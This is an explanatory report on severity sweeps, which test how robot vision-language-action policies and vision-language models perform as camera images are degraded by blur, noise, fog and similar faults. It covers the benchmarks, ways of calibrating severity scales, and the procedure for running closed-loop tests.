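# Testing how robots and other embodied AI agents cope with degraded vision: the design and reading of severity sweeps

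## What a severity sweep is and where it came from

A severity sweep tests how well a robot, or any other AI system that acts through a body, copes as its camera images get worse. The tester runs the system on the same tasks several times, degrading the images more each time, and plots performance against the amount of degradation. Cameras on working robots shake, get dirty, lose focus and operate in fog and poor light, while the data used to train the robots' control software are mostly clean. A sweep measures how much this mismatch reduces performance.

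In *StableVLA* (2026), Fu, Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a bowl and put it on a plate. The ten tasks came from LIBERO-Spatial, one part of the *LIBERO* (2023) benchmark. Each scene has two identical bowls, and only position distinguishes the correct one. A program blurred the camera images to imitate an out-of-focus lens before they reached the control software. Fu and colleagues used the three strongest blur levels on a standard five-level scale, running 500 attempts at each, plus 500 on clean images. The systems they tested included π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of the open model OpenVLA.

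| Share of attempts that succeeded (%) | Clean | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.4 | 43.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.6 | 85.6 | 69.4 | 46.8 |

On clean images, π0.5 beats OpenVLA-OFT by almost six points. At level 3, it succeeds less than half as often as it did on clean images, and about half as often as OpenVLA-OFT. Someone choosing by clean scores would therefore pick the model that copes worse with this fault.

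### The parts of the test

The simulated arm, its cameras and its software form an *embodied agent*, an AI system that perceives an environment through sensors and acts in it, physically or in simulation. The *policy* is the part of the agent that turns observations into actions. π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT are both *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), policies that take camera images and an instruction and return robot actions. Developers commonly build a VLA by adapting a *vision-language model* (VLM), a general model that takes images and text and returns text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAs as the dominant approach to robot policies that must work outside their training conditions.

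An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from a set starting state to success, failure or time-out. The *success rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task. The rules for ending an episode differ between tests. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) stops a robot arm after 220 steps. *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) gives a navigating agent 300 steps and requires the agent itself to declare that it has arrived, so an agent that reaches its goal but doesn't stop there fails the episode.

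The definition of the sweep needs little notation. Let x be a camera image and s a severity level. A *corruption* is a function c(x, s) that returns a degraded version of x, with c(x, 0) = x, so that level 0 stands for the clean image. The function follows a general rule, such as "blur with a disc of this radius", and takes no account of which agent will receive the result. At time step t an uncorrupted policy f would compute its action as

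a(t) = f(x(t), instruction).

In a sweep it computes

a(t) = f(c(x(t), s), instruction),

and the tester leaves everything else alone: the tasks, the starting states, the rule for success. After N episodes at severity s,

SR(s) = (number of episodes completed at severity s) / N.

The *degradation curve* is SR(s) plotted against s. Many corruptions, such as noise, are random and differ each time they are applied. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), which uses similar notation for still images, fixes the random seed for each image so that the same image at the same severity is always corrupted in the same way.

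Papers often report two numbers from the curve. *Retention* is performance under corruption divided by the same agent's performance on clean images, SR(s)/SR(0). At level 5 of the blur, π0.5 retains about 7% of its clean performance and OpenVLA-OFT about 51%. *Threshold severity* is the severity at which performance crosses a limit the tester set in advance. If the limit is 50% success, OpenVLA-OFT crosses it between levels 4 and 5, and π0.5 crosses it before level 3. The π0.5 crossing can't be located more precisely because levels 1 and 2 were not tested.

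In the formula, the action a(t) moves the arm, which changes the next image, x(t+1). A test in which actions affect later images runs in a *closed loop*. Suppose that blur leads the policy to close the gripper a centimetre too far to the left and the bowl tips. The next image is also blurred, and it shows a tipped bowl, a scene that may never have occurred in the policy's training. Errors can accumulate in this way, though a policy can also detect a miss and try again. Either way, two episodes that begin from the same state at different severities soon contain different images.

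Blur should matter to a policy because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Fu and colleagues also built a policy and trained it with mild cropping and colour changes, but with none of the corruptions in the test. For that policy, the whole sweep measures behaviour under distribution shift. If they had included blurred images in the training set, the same curve would have measured only how well the policy had learned to handle a fault from its training data.

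### From photographs to robots

Raising a stimulus in steps and recording the response is a method from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates controlled stimuli to the behaviour they produce, and is much older than machine learning. In *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) argued for using it on image-recognition models. Computer vision researchers at the time judged a model by a summary score over a large set of photographs, which doesn't show the conditions under which the model fails. A psychologist would instead vary one property of the image and plot accuracy against it to find the point at which the subject can no longer recognise the object. This plot is called an *item-response curve*, and a degradation curve is the same kind of plot with a robot as the subject.

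In the same year, *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) presented curves of this kind for four image classifiers tested on 10,000 photographs. To find the level at which accuracy begins to fall, Dodge and Karam raised blur in nine steps and noise in ten, and also varied contrast and two types of compression. Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most, while compression had almost no effect until image quality was very low. At a noise level where average accuracy had fallen below 20%, people could still recognise the objects easily. The images therefore still held information that the networks failed to use, a kind of failure this report calls *brittle perception*.

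The standard set of corruptions came three years later, in Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection for object recognition, and applied 15 corruptions from four families: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as compression. Each corruption has five levels, so the resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, contains 75 versions of the test. They describe the levels as running from "negligible to pulverizing", and the design relies on the assumption that a higher level is harder. Saxena and colleagues call this assumption severity monotonicity and doubt that it holds for VLMs.

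Hendrycks and Dietterich also said that developers should not train a model on the ImageNet-C corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test how a model handles faults that are new to it. They said anyone who does train on them should say so.

ImageNet-C is designed much like a severity sweep, but its two scores add up errors across severity levels and so lose the shape of the curve. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich sum a classifier's error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. The average over all 15 corruptions is the *mean corruption error*, with AlexNet at 100. A companion measure first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so that it captures only the decline. The two measures can disagree badly. ResNet-50, a newer network, scored 76.7 on the first and 105.0 on the second. It made fewer errors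 than AlexNet on corrupted photographs mainly because it made fewer errors on all photographs, and its decline was slightly worse. Comparing raw success rates between robot policies of unequal skill likewise confuses general skill with resistance to corruption. The modern sweep takes its corruptions and five-step scale from ImageNet-C, but the practice of looking at the whole curve is closer to psychophysics.

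Chattopadhyay and colleagues extended the method to agents that move. They took four corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's collection, added low light, a narrower field of view and a cracked lens, and applied them to the camera of a simulated robot navigating apartments. Five of the seven faults had levels from 1 to 5. The faults affected navigation differently from recognition of still images, so a ranking of faults from ImageNet-C cannot replace a test of the robot.

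Benchmarks for VLAs followed in 2025 and 2026, most of them extensions of LIBERO. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied lighting and sensor noise along with camera position, object layout and other features of the task, and reported that success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) focused on image faults that occur while the robot is acting, including late frames and conflicting images from two cameras. Chen and colleagues tested seven VLAs under 22 kinds of disturbance at three levels, and compared every disturbed episode with a clean one that had the same task and random seed. Cui and colleagues extended the sweep to hardware faults, including a camera knocked out of position, a miscalibrated arm and worn gripper pads. Pooled over eight models and eleven such faults, success fell from 93.2% with the hardware intact to 91.4, 84.5, 76.7, 59.1 and 50.9% at levels 1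 to 5. Not all of these faults corrupt the image, but the test works the same way.

### Single-level and adversarial tests

A *single-level stress test* applies a fault at one strength. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026), for example, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 to every pixel and compares the result with the score on clean images. Such a test needs few runs, and it is enough when the tester knows the exact condition the robot will face. But it measures performance at only one strength, and the choice of strength can decide the conclusion.

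Fu and colleagues' results for Gaussian noise, on the same bowl-and-plate tasks, show how misleading a single severity level can be. π0.5 succeeded in 98.4% of episodes at level 3, exactly its clean score, then in 92.0% at level 4 and 29.8% at level 5. Someone testing only one level would have reported no harm from noise at level 3 but a collapse at level 5. OpenVLA-OFT scored 90.4%, 89.2% and 67.8% at the same levels, so it trailed π0.5 at levels 3 and 4 but was far ahead at level 5. Testers need results from several levels to see that the ranking reverses and roughly where.

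In an *adversarial test*, the tester searches for the worst change an opponent could make to an image against a particular model, whereas a sweep applies faults that occur without regard to the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to each for a classifier f and an image x with correct label y. Corruption robustness is the average, over corruptions c drawn from a set C, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y. Adversarial robustness is the minimum, over all changes δ smaller than some budget b, of the probability that f(x + δ) = y.

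Ordinary and adversarial image faults can differ widely in their effects. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested a simulated robot arm carrying out LIBERO tasks under the control of OpenVLA, with a small image patch placed in its camera view. The arm failed in 23.5% of episodes with no patch, in 39.5% with an ordinary patch, and in every episode with a patch optimised against the model using full access to its workings. A smooth degradation curve therefore doesn't show that a robot can withstand an attacker, and a model that fails against an optimised patch may still do well in fog. Dodge and Karam defended their own choice of faults by arguing that such carefully chosen noise is unlikely to occur in practice. That is fair for a camera nobody has a motive to fool, but a robot that someone does have a motive to fool needs both tests.

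### Three questions about a curve

Readers want to learn from a degradation curve how much performance the agent loses, why it loses it, and whether the robot is safe to use. The curve is much more informative about some of these questions than others.

A severity sweep comes closest to measuring how much performance is lost, provided the reader looks at the height of the curve as well as its slope. In Chen and colleagues' motion blur results, π0.5 retained 67.0% of its clean performance at the mildest level, 35.6% at the next and 0.5% at the most severe. Another VLA, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% at all three levels. Its curve is almost flat, but the model is not immune to motion blur, because it had already lost about a third of its performance at the mildest level, as much as π0.5 had.

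The curve shows very little about why performance fell. A fall from 90% to 40% may mean that the blur removed information any policy would need for the task, that the policy's perception is brittle, or that one small early mistake grew in the closed loop. All three can produce the same curve. High scores are ambiguous too. *LIBERO-VPro* includes tests that hide some or all of the target object in the camera images, and π0.5 still succeeded in 93.4% of those episodes, against 97.2% normally. *LIBERO-VPro* suggests that the models probably rely on learned expectations about where things are and on whatever else is visible in the scene. A policy that barely uses its view of the target will keep scoring well however severely the target's image is corrupted.

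A success rate is not enough to judge safety. An arm that knocks over a glass but still delivers the bowl to the plate counts as a success, while one that stands motionless until time runs out counts as a failure, though it may hurt nobody. Safety is better measured by the *hazard rate*, the share of episodes that contain a defined unsafe event, whether or not the task succeeds. A decision about deployment also depends on *exposure*, or how often the robot will meet a given condition at a given severity. OpenVLA-OFT's 46.8% success rate under the strongest blur is compatible with any hazard rate. Estimating the risk from that blur for a particular robot would require both the hazard rate and how often the robot's lens goes that far out of focus.

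## Choosing the image faults and setting their severity

Before running a sweep, the tester decides which faults to apply and how strong to make each level. Either choice can determine the result. A policy will look robust if level 3 of a fault barely alters the image, and a snow test is useless for a robot that works only in a warehouse.

### Which faults to include

The list of faults should come from the robot's own cameras and surroundings. A practical way to build it is to trace the image from the scene to the policy and ask what can go wrong at each stage. The classification in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) suits this method. It labels each fault by the stage where it arises (the environment, the optics and sensor, image processing and compression, or transfer to the computer) and by its visible effect,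 such as noise, blur or occlusion. Together, the two labels give twelve groups.

Faults need both labels because some that look alike behave differently. An out-of-focus lens, a moving camera and a strong noise filter all blur the picture. But focus blur varies with each object's distance, motion blur has a direction and depends on exposure time, and a noise filter often smooths the whole picture evenly. Becker and colleagues warn that an object detector that copes with a benchmark's "Gaussian blur" may still fail under motion blur or defocus.

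Sorted by stage, and with depth sensors added, the main candidates are these:

| Where the fault arises | Examples | Possible unit of severity |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and air | Fog, rain, snow, smoke | Visibility in metres |
| Lighting | Darkness, glare, flicker | Illuminance in lux |
| Lens | Poor focus, dirt, droplets, cracks | Blur width in pixels; share of the view covered |
| Camera movement | Motion blur, wobble | Speed and exposure time |
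| Sensor | Random noise, dead pixels, lost rows | Noise level; share of pixels lost |
| Image processing | Wrong colour balance, heavy compression | Size of the colour error; bits per second |
| Transmission | Late, frozen, missing or garbled frames | Delay in milliseconds; share of frames lost |
| Depth sensor | Missing readings, wrong distances | Share of readings missing; error in millimetres |

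Few robots need to be tested on every fault in the table. A camera fixed above a workbench doesn't move, so motion blur affects only the arm and whatever it carries. A camera on the arm's wrist blurs the whole view when the arm swings, and it may not be able to focus on objects close to the gripper. Weather and dirt matter most for a robot that works outdoors.

Electronic faults are easy to overlook because ImageNet-C has few of them. Becker and colleagues tested an object detector on 5,000 photographs under 59 kinds of degradation, 16 of which imitated real camera failures, such as a damaged focus motor, memory errors or a bad cable. These failures produced abrupt breakdowns that the usual benchmark corruptions don't represent well. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) adds six corruptions to fill part of this gap, including dead pixels, lost scan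 lines and scattered spots that imitate dust or droplets.

Depth cameras need separate fault types because they often return no reading from glass or shiny metal, and their errors can grow with distance. A stereo depth camera computes distance from the shift of a point between the images from two lenses. The error at distance z is roughly z²e/(fB), where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and e is the error in the measured shift, in pixels. With f = 600 pixels, B = 5 cm and e = a quarter of a pixel, the error is about 2 mm at half a metre and 7.5 cm at three metres. Adding the same noise to every reading will not reproduce this pattern. The navigation benchmark NavTrust includes depth faults among its corruptions.

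Faults can also occur together. In dim light, a camera typically lengthens its exposure, which adds motion blur, and amplifies its signal, which makes noise more visible. Applying one fault at a time keeps the curve easy to interpret, but a robot that works at night needs at least one test that combines faults. In that test, the blur filter should run before the noise filter, because blur affects the image before the sensor adds noise. In the reverse order, the blur filter would smooth away the noise.

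### Filters and changes to the scene

Most sweeps apply a filter to the finished image. The same filter works on a simulator, a recorded video or a live camera feed, and it leaves the scene itself unchanged. But most filters use only pixel colours, while the look of real fog or darkness also depends on distances and materials in the scene. Real fog, for example, hides distant objects more than near ones. Darkening the image leaves shadows in place, even though switching off one of two lamps would move them.

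The alternative is to change the scene or the camera's position. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, organise such changes with an idea from computer graphics, in which a program computes an image from a description of the scene. They write this as

I = F(M, V, L, G),

where M stands for material, V for viewpoint, L for lighting and G for geometry. Material covers dark surfaces, transparent ones, mirror-like reflections, busy textures and objects that blend into the background. Viewpoint covers odd camera angles, objects cut off by the edge of the frame and objects that appear very small. Lighting means too much or too little light, over the whole image or part of it. Geometry covers hidden objects, soft objects that have changed shape, stacks and clutter. That makes 16 types, and many of them have no counterpart in ImageNet-C. A glass cup is hard to make out even through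 a perfect camera.

Wu and colleagues assembled about 7,200 test items from existing datasets, edited images and new photographs, and gave them to 16 VLMs. On one subset, they asked the same questions about each scene before and after editing it to add stress. Accuracy fell from 64.3% to 40.1% for the Qwen3.6 models and from 51.0% to 35.5% for the Qwen3-VL models. InternVL3.5 barely changed, from 10.0% to 9.9%, but it had little accuracy to lose. Across the whole benchmark, stress from geometry did the most harm to locating objects and reasoning about space, while stress from material and lighting more often harmed recognition, so the choice of fault partly determines which ability a test measures.

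*RoboStressBench* uses still images, and its categories are types of stress rather than levels. To turn a category into a sweep, the tester needs a quantity to vary in steps, such as the brightness of a lamp, the camera angle in degrees or the share of the target that is hidden. Scene changes can also make the task itself harder for a robot. Clutter blocks the gripper as well as the view, so success may fall for reasons unrelated to vision. Of the seven kinds of change in *LIBERO-Plus*, which include a reworded instruction and a different starting pose for the arm, only sensor noise degrades the finished image. A filter is better for faults inside the camera, and a scene change for faults in the world, provided the tester checks that the task is still equally feasible.

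### Keeping the test faults out of training

The reason for Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule against training on the test corruptions is that the corruptions are only a sample. Nobody can list every fault a robot will meet, so the tester uses a few and hopes that the results carry over to others. Once a developer has trained on those few, a good score shows only that the policy has learned to handle those particular faults.

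A network can quickly learn to handle a particular fault. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, retrained image classifiers on corrupted versions of about 12,000 photographs and found that five passes through the data were usually enough to see progress. For a standard ResNet-50, average accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.65 across the full range of glass blur (distortion like that of frosted glass) and from 0.43 to 0.58 under frost. Such gains are useful for a robot that will encounter frost, but they are poor evidence of how it would handle a fault that nobody anticipated.

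Faults with different names can have nearly the same effect. In the same study, networks performed about equally well under Gaussian noise and uniform noise until the noise had destroyed most of the visual information, so training on one and testing on the other would be a weak test of generalisation. It is safer to hold out a whole family of faults, for example by training with noise and colour changes and testing with blur. A strict separation is impossible for VLAs, since the web photographs used to train their VLMs already include blurred and compressed pictures. The tester can still ask the developer for a list of the image changes deliberately added in training, and publish it beside the curve. The developer should also not use the test faults to choose between versions of a policy, because that too fits the policy to the test.

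A developer who knows that a robot will work in fog should train it on fog. The tester then needs a fault that was held out of training to learn how the robot copes with unknown faults.

### Copying a parameter table

The cheapest way to set levels is to copy them from ImageNet-C or another toolkit. Copying allows comparison with earlier results from the same code, but the numbers 1 to 5 have no fixed meaning outside it. Becker and colleagues show this by measuring how much each level changes an image. One of their measures is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1, let MSE be the average squared difference between the clean and corrupted pixels. Then

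PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE),

in decibels (dB). A lower PSNR means a stronger corruption. At 20 dB the typical pixel error is a tenth of the full range from black to white.

Two toolkits that Becker and colleagues measured include a five-level corruption called "Gaussian blur". One toolkit follows ImageNet-C and the other comes from research on image quality.

| PSNR of "Gaussian blur" (dB) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
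|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C version | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Image-quality version | no change | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |

Level 3 of the image-quality version is about as strong as level 1 of the ImageNet-C version, and level 1 of the image-quality version has no effect. Policies tested at "blur level 3" therefore can't be ranked against each other if they were tested with different toolkits.

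Some scales are irregular even within one toolkit. In the ImageNet-C family, level 4 of frost changes the image slightly less than level 3. The elastic transform, which warps the picture, becomes much milder between levels 2 and 3, as its PSNR rises from 12.8 to 18.7 dB. Verbal labels are no more reliable than numbered levels. Saxena and colleagues set their "high" Gaussian noise at a standard deviation of 0.10, which gives a calculated PSNR of about 20 dB. This is between levels 1 and 2 of the ImageNet-C noise, which have PSNRs of 22.3 and 19.0 dB.

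The effect of copied settings also depends on image size. A blur five pixels wide covers over 2% of the width of a 224-pixel image, but only 0.4% of a 1,280-pixel one. Anyone who copies settings should therefore use them at the resolution they were designed for, or rescale them.

### Matching image similarity

Instead of copying parameters, the tester can adjust them until each level reaches a chosen PSNR. Zhang and colleagues did this for their six sensor faults, using 500 images from each dataset. They targeted about 25 dB at level 1 and 12–14 dB at level 5, a range they took from the ImageNet-C corruptions. These targets correspond to pixel errors of about 6% of the full range at level 1 and 20–25% at level 5. They also required each level to be stronger than the one before, and set the levels before evaluating any model so they couldn't adjust the scale to suit a result.

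They added targets for the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two images by their brightness, contrast and pattern. For patches x and y with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σxy, it is

SSIM = [(2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂)] / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)],

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for an image is the average over its patches, and identical images score 1. Zhang and colleagues wanted a high SSIM at level 1 and 0.30–0.40 at level 5.

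PSNR was much easier to match across faults than SSIM. At level 5 on ImageNet photographs, all six faults had a PSNR between 11.4 and 12.8 dB, but their SSIM ranged from 0.14 for salt-and-pepper noise to 0.67 for large masked patches. A patch destroys one region and leaves the rest intact, while noise disturbs every region a little, so no single setting can make the two equal on both measures.

The range applies only to the six new faults. Zhang and colleagues took four others from ImageNet-C without adjusting them, and these don't fit the range. Fog is already at 14.4 dB at level 1, while JPEG compression is still at 24.7 dB at level 5, which by PSNR is about as mild as the weakest sensor fault.

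Corruptions with equal PSNR can also differ in difficulty. This study tested three concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that make each prediction from a set of named concepts. The models scored 70 to 75% on clean ImageNet photographs. They still scored 47 to 54% with masked patches at level 5 (11.8 dB), but only 5 to 9% with Gaussian noise at level 5 (13.4 dB), even though the noise changed the pixels less. For a robot arm, patches could easily be the more harmful corruption. A small patch over the bowl would hardly affect PSNR but could make the task impossible, whereas a uniform change in brightness lowers PSNR a great deal and may hide nothing.

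SSIM also needs care because its value depends on software settings. For the strongest ImageNet-C Gaussian noise, Becker and colleagues report values equivalent to an SSIM of 0.93, and Zhang and colleagues report 0.17. They used different photographs, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A tester who calibrates with SSIM should publish the code.

### Using the limits of human recognition

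Human performance provides a reference point for severity that pixel measures lack. If people can still recognise the objects at a severity level where the policy fails, brittle perception is a plausible explanation.

Shen and colleagues built a scale of this kind for 14 corruptions. They measured the loss of visual information with *visual information fidelity* (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the information in the original image survives. Their severity measure is

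Δ = max(0, 1 − VIF),

which runs from 0 for the original to 1 when nothing is left. Then 7,718 people recruited online saw images for a fifth of a second each and chose one of 16 categories. Human accuracy declined slowly as Δ rose and then, past a turning point, fell quickly. The position of the turning point depended on the corruption. Under uniform noise it came at a Δ of about 0.8. Four types of noise had nearly the same human curve, and so did five types of blur, so a tester could reuse human data within each of those groups.

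On this scale, ImageNet-C's five levels cover only 33% to 59% of the range from 0 to 1, depending on the corruption. The Gaussian noise levels almost entirely miss the lower half, which changes how two related networks rank. SIN beats SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but loses to it when Shen and colleagues average accuracy over the whole range. A sweep without mild levels can't distinguish a policy that fails at low severity from one that fails only at high severity.

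The human limit is a useful reference point, but an image can still contain usable information beyond it. Under Gaussian noise with Δ above 0.85, the three best networks were more accurate than people. The human task was also to name an object after a brief glimpse, which doesn't require locating it to within a centimetre as a robot's task might, so blur may ruin a grasp long before it prevents recognition. For an arm, it would be better to have people mark the grasp point on the corrupted image and measure their error. VIF also can't measure the severity of faults that shift or warp the picture.

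### Using physical units

A severity level in physical units describes a condition that someone can measure on the robot. For example, the camera and the movement determine the length of motion blur.

Suppose that a camera turns at ω radians per second while its shutter is open for t seconds. It turns through an angle of ωt. Near the centre of the image, a small angle corresponds to a distance on the sensor equal to the focal length times that angle, so with f in pixels the blur length is roughly

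b = f × ω × t.

For a focal length f = 600 pixels, turning speed ω = 1 radian per second (about 57 degrees per second) and exposure time t = 1/50 second, the blur is b = 600 × 1 × 0.02 = 12 pixels. Halving the speed gives 6 pixels. Shortening the exposure to 1/200 second gives 3 pixels at the original speed. At the original speed and exposure, the blur grows to about 15 pixels towards the sides of a 640-pixel-wide image.

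The formula can also convert blur width into turning speed. Saxena and colleagues set motion blur with filters 5, 9 and 15 pixels wide. On this camera, those widths correspond roughly to turning at 0.4, 0.75 and 1.25 radians per second. An engineer can compare these speeds with the robot's logs to see whether the "high" setting corresponds to an everyday turn or one the motors can't perform.

Policies often shrink the camera image before using it, and reducing a 640-pixel width to 224 shrinks a 12-pixel blur to about 4 pixels. The tester should either apply the blur before shrinking the image or scale the blur by the same factor. The formula also covers only blur from the camera turning. When a camera moves sideways at speed v past an object at distance z, the blur is about f × v × t / z. At 0.2 metres per second, an object 30 cm away blurs by 8 pixels and one 3 metres away by less than one.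 A filter that blurs the whole image equally can't reproduce this difference.

Fog follows a similar formula. The share of an object's contrast that survives at distance d is exp(−βd), where β measures the fog's density. If visibility is defined as the distance at which 5% of contrast remains, β is about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 50 metres, an object one metre away keeps 94% of its contrast and one 30 metres away keeps about 17%. Fog that barely affects a robot arm at a workbench can therefore be severe for an outdoor vehicle.

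Physical units can connect a curve to exposure, which the other three methods can't do on their own. They don't make different faults comparable, since there is no basis for equating 12 pixels of blur with 50 metres of visibility. They also depend on the filter reproducing the real effect reasonably well, which has to be checked against real weather and lenses. Where the robot's conditions are known, physical units are the best basis for the scale, with PSNR reported alongside so that others can compare strengths.

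### Does a stronger-looking fault do more harm?

All of these scales order images by some measure of visible or physical change. Saxena and colleagues tested whether such an order predicts difficulty for VLMs. Their benchmark has 49 kinds of image change, of which 42 come in low, mid and high versions and seven are either on or off, making 133 settings. They applied these settings to 869 questions from MMBench, which depend heavily on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which demand more reasoning. The preprint covers 11 open models from four families, and its main averages use nine of them. The conference version covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and its main conclusion is the same.

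Across fault types, how degraded an image looked was a poor predictor of how much scores fell. Reducing an image to a tenth of its brightness, the "high" setting, lowered MMBench scores by 1.6 percentage points, while glass blur at its "low" setting lowered them by 8.1 points. The largest losses, between 26 and 34 points, came from the strongest setting of "upsample", which enlarges an image by interpolating between its pixels. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, though it removes no information. Saxena and colleagues suggest that VLMs depend on the local arrangement of pixels because most of them process images in small patches, but they didn't test that explanation.

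Even within one type of fault, higher severity didn't always reduce accuracy more. Saxena and colleagues found that models lost more accuracy at one severity level than at the next level up in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. The rank correlation between severity and accuracy loss, which would be 1 if loss always rose with severity, averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

These violation rates probably exaggerate the problem. Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of the low settings lower the MMBench score by at most one point. When a corruption has almost no effect, small chance differences decide the order of its three levels, and five of the six possible orders count as violations. Saxena and colleagues rule out random variation because they used fixed seeds, but the order can still depend on which questions were in the sample. MMMU-Pro is also a weak test of any image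 severity scale, since removing the picture lowers the models' scores by only 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench.

The glass blur result is harder to dismiss because the low setting did more harm on MMBench than the high one in all four model families. The InternVL3.5 models lost 9.8 points at the low setting, 8.3 at the middle one and 7.1 at the high one. Glass blur scrambles nearby pixels and also smooths the picture, and Saxena and colleagues raised the setting that controls the smoothing. Heavier smoothing may hide some of the scrambling. If so, raising the setting weakened the part of the fault that did the damage.

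These are answers to questions about still pictures. In *Image Quality Assessment for Embodied AI*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) come closer to robots by asking whether an image that looks good to people is also useful to a robot. They applied 30 distortions to each of 1,230 clean images of manipulation scenes, each at one of five strengths matched to human perception. This gave 36,900 pairs of clean and distorted images. They then gave both images in each pair to 15 VLAs and scored how closely the resulting actions agreed in position, rotation and gripper state.

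Severity levels matched for people did not affect VLAs equally. Gaussian denoising, which smooths an image to remove noise, seriously disrupted the models at level 1, while block interpolation had no significant effect even at level 5. PSNR predicted the VLAs' scores weakly, with rank correlations between 0.23 and 0.28 for the three parts of the action, and SSIM did somewhat better at 0.36 to 0.49. The best measure reached 0.64 to 0.77 after training on the VLAs' scores, whereas measures of this kind reach about 0.9 when predicting human judgements.

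The VLAs' scores also correlated weakly with one another. The average rank correlation between two models was only about 0.25, so a scale tuned to be evenly difficult for one VLA will probably be uneven for another.

A changed action isn't necessarily wrong, since there are many ways to pick up a cup. Li and colleagues therefore also ran about 1,500 trials on a real arm, using the easiest task for each scene. The average action score for each distortion had a rank correlation of just over 0.6 with the results on the arm. The correlation was below 0.5 for scores from VLMs describing the same tasks in words. The action scores could help a tester choose which faults to try first, but neither single predicted actions nor still-image questions can replace episodes on the robot.

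### What a level number allows the reader to compare

Readers can use level numbers to compare results within one corruption type when the code, image size and settings are the same. For example, they can compare the success rates of two policies at level 4 of the same blur. If one policy does worse at level 4 than at level 3, they can attribute the drop to a stronger fault only if the tester has confirmed that level 4 is stronger. The tester has to check because a higher level is not always a stronger fault, as the frost and elastic-transform scales show.

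Sharing a severity level doesn't make two types of corruption comparable. A policy that retains 80% of its performance at fog level 3 and 50% at blur level 3 isn't necessarily more resistant to fog, because the toolkit's makers may have chosen milder fog. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their own levels, even after calibrating them. An average over all corruptions at level 3 is also unreliable, since it mixes strong and weak faults in proportions nobody chose deliberately.

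Testers could partly correct for unequal difficulty with a reference policy, as Hendrycks and Dietterich did with AlexNet, but VLAs agree so little that a different reference might well produce a different ranking. To compare two faults on a particular robot, testers need to measure severity in physical units and know how often the robot meets each level. For example, an engineer can usefully report that a warehouse robot fails at a turning speed it reaches every minute and in fog it will never encounter.

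The steps between levels aren't equal either. In the ImageNet-C version of Gaussian blur, PSNR falls by 3.2 dB from level 1 to level 2 and by 0.9 dB from level 3 to level 4. A steep drop in the curve between two levels may reflect a large step in the scale rather than a sudden weakness in the policy. Plotting success against blur length or PSNR removes much of this ambiguity. A threshold severity is also more useful when given as "9 pixels of blur" than as "level 3.4". So that others can repeat the test, the tester should publish the toolkit and its version, the parameters at each level, the image size, the order of any combined filters and a measured strength for every level.

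## Corrupting the camera feed while the agent acts

After choosing the faults and their levels, the tester has to apply them while the robot is moving. This means deciding which cameras to degrade, when the fault begins, how it changes from one frame to the next, and what happens to the robot's other inputs. Two tests with the same filter at the same levels can give quite different curves if they differ on these points.

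### The loop

For each episode, the procedure is as follows.

1. Put the robot and the objects in their starting state, and set the random seeds for the simulator, the policy and the corruption.
2. Render an image from each simulated camera, or capture one from each real camera.
3. Apply the corruption, at the chosen severity, to the images from the chosen cameras.
4. Resize the images if the policy requires it, and pass them to the policy with the instruction and the robot's joint readings.
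5. Execute the actions that the policy returns.
6. Go back to step 2, and continue until success, failure or time-out.

At step 3 the program must start from a fresh clean image each time. If it filters the previous corrupted image again, the blur builds up over the episode and no longer matches the severity level. The clean runs should use the same code with severity set to 0, so that the corruption is the only difference. On a real robot, a slow filter also delays the image, which is a second fault. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) timed their image processing on a real arm that needed a new action every 50 milliseconds. It took at most 9.7 milliseconds.

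The "clean" images need checking too. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) describes a rendering bug in the official software for RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, that garbled images in 8 of 1,200 episodes with no added faults. Fixing the bug turned three failures into successes over 200 paired episodes. The effect on the published score was small, but a program that flags abnormal frames takes little effort to run and can catch such bugs before they distort results more seriously.

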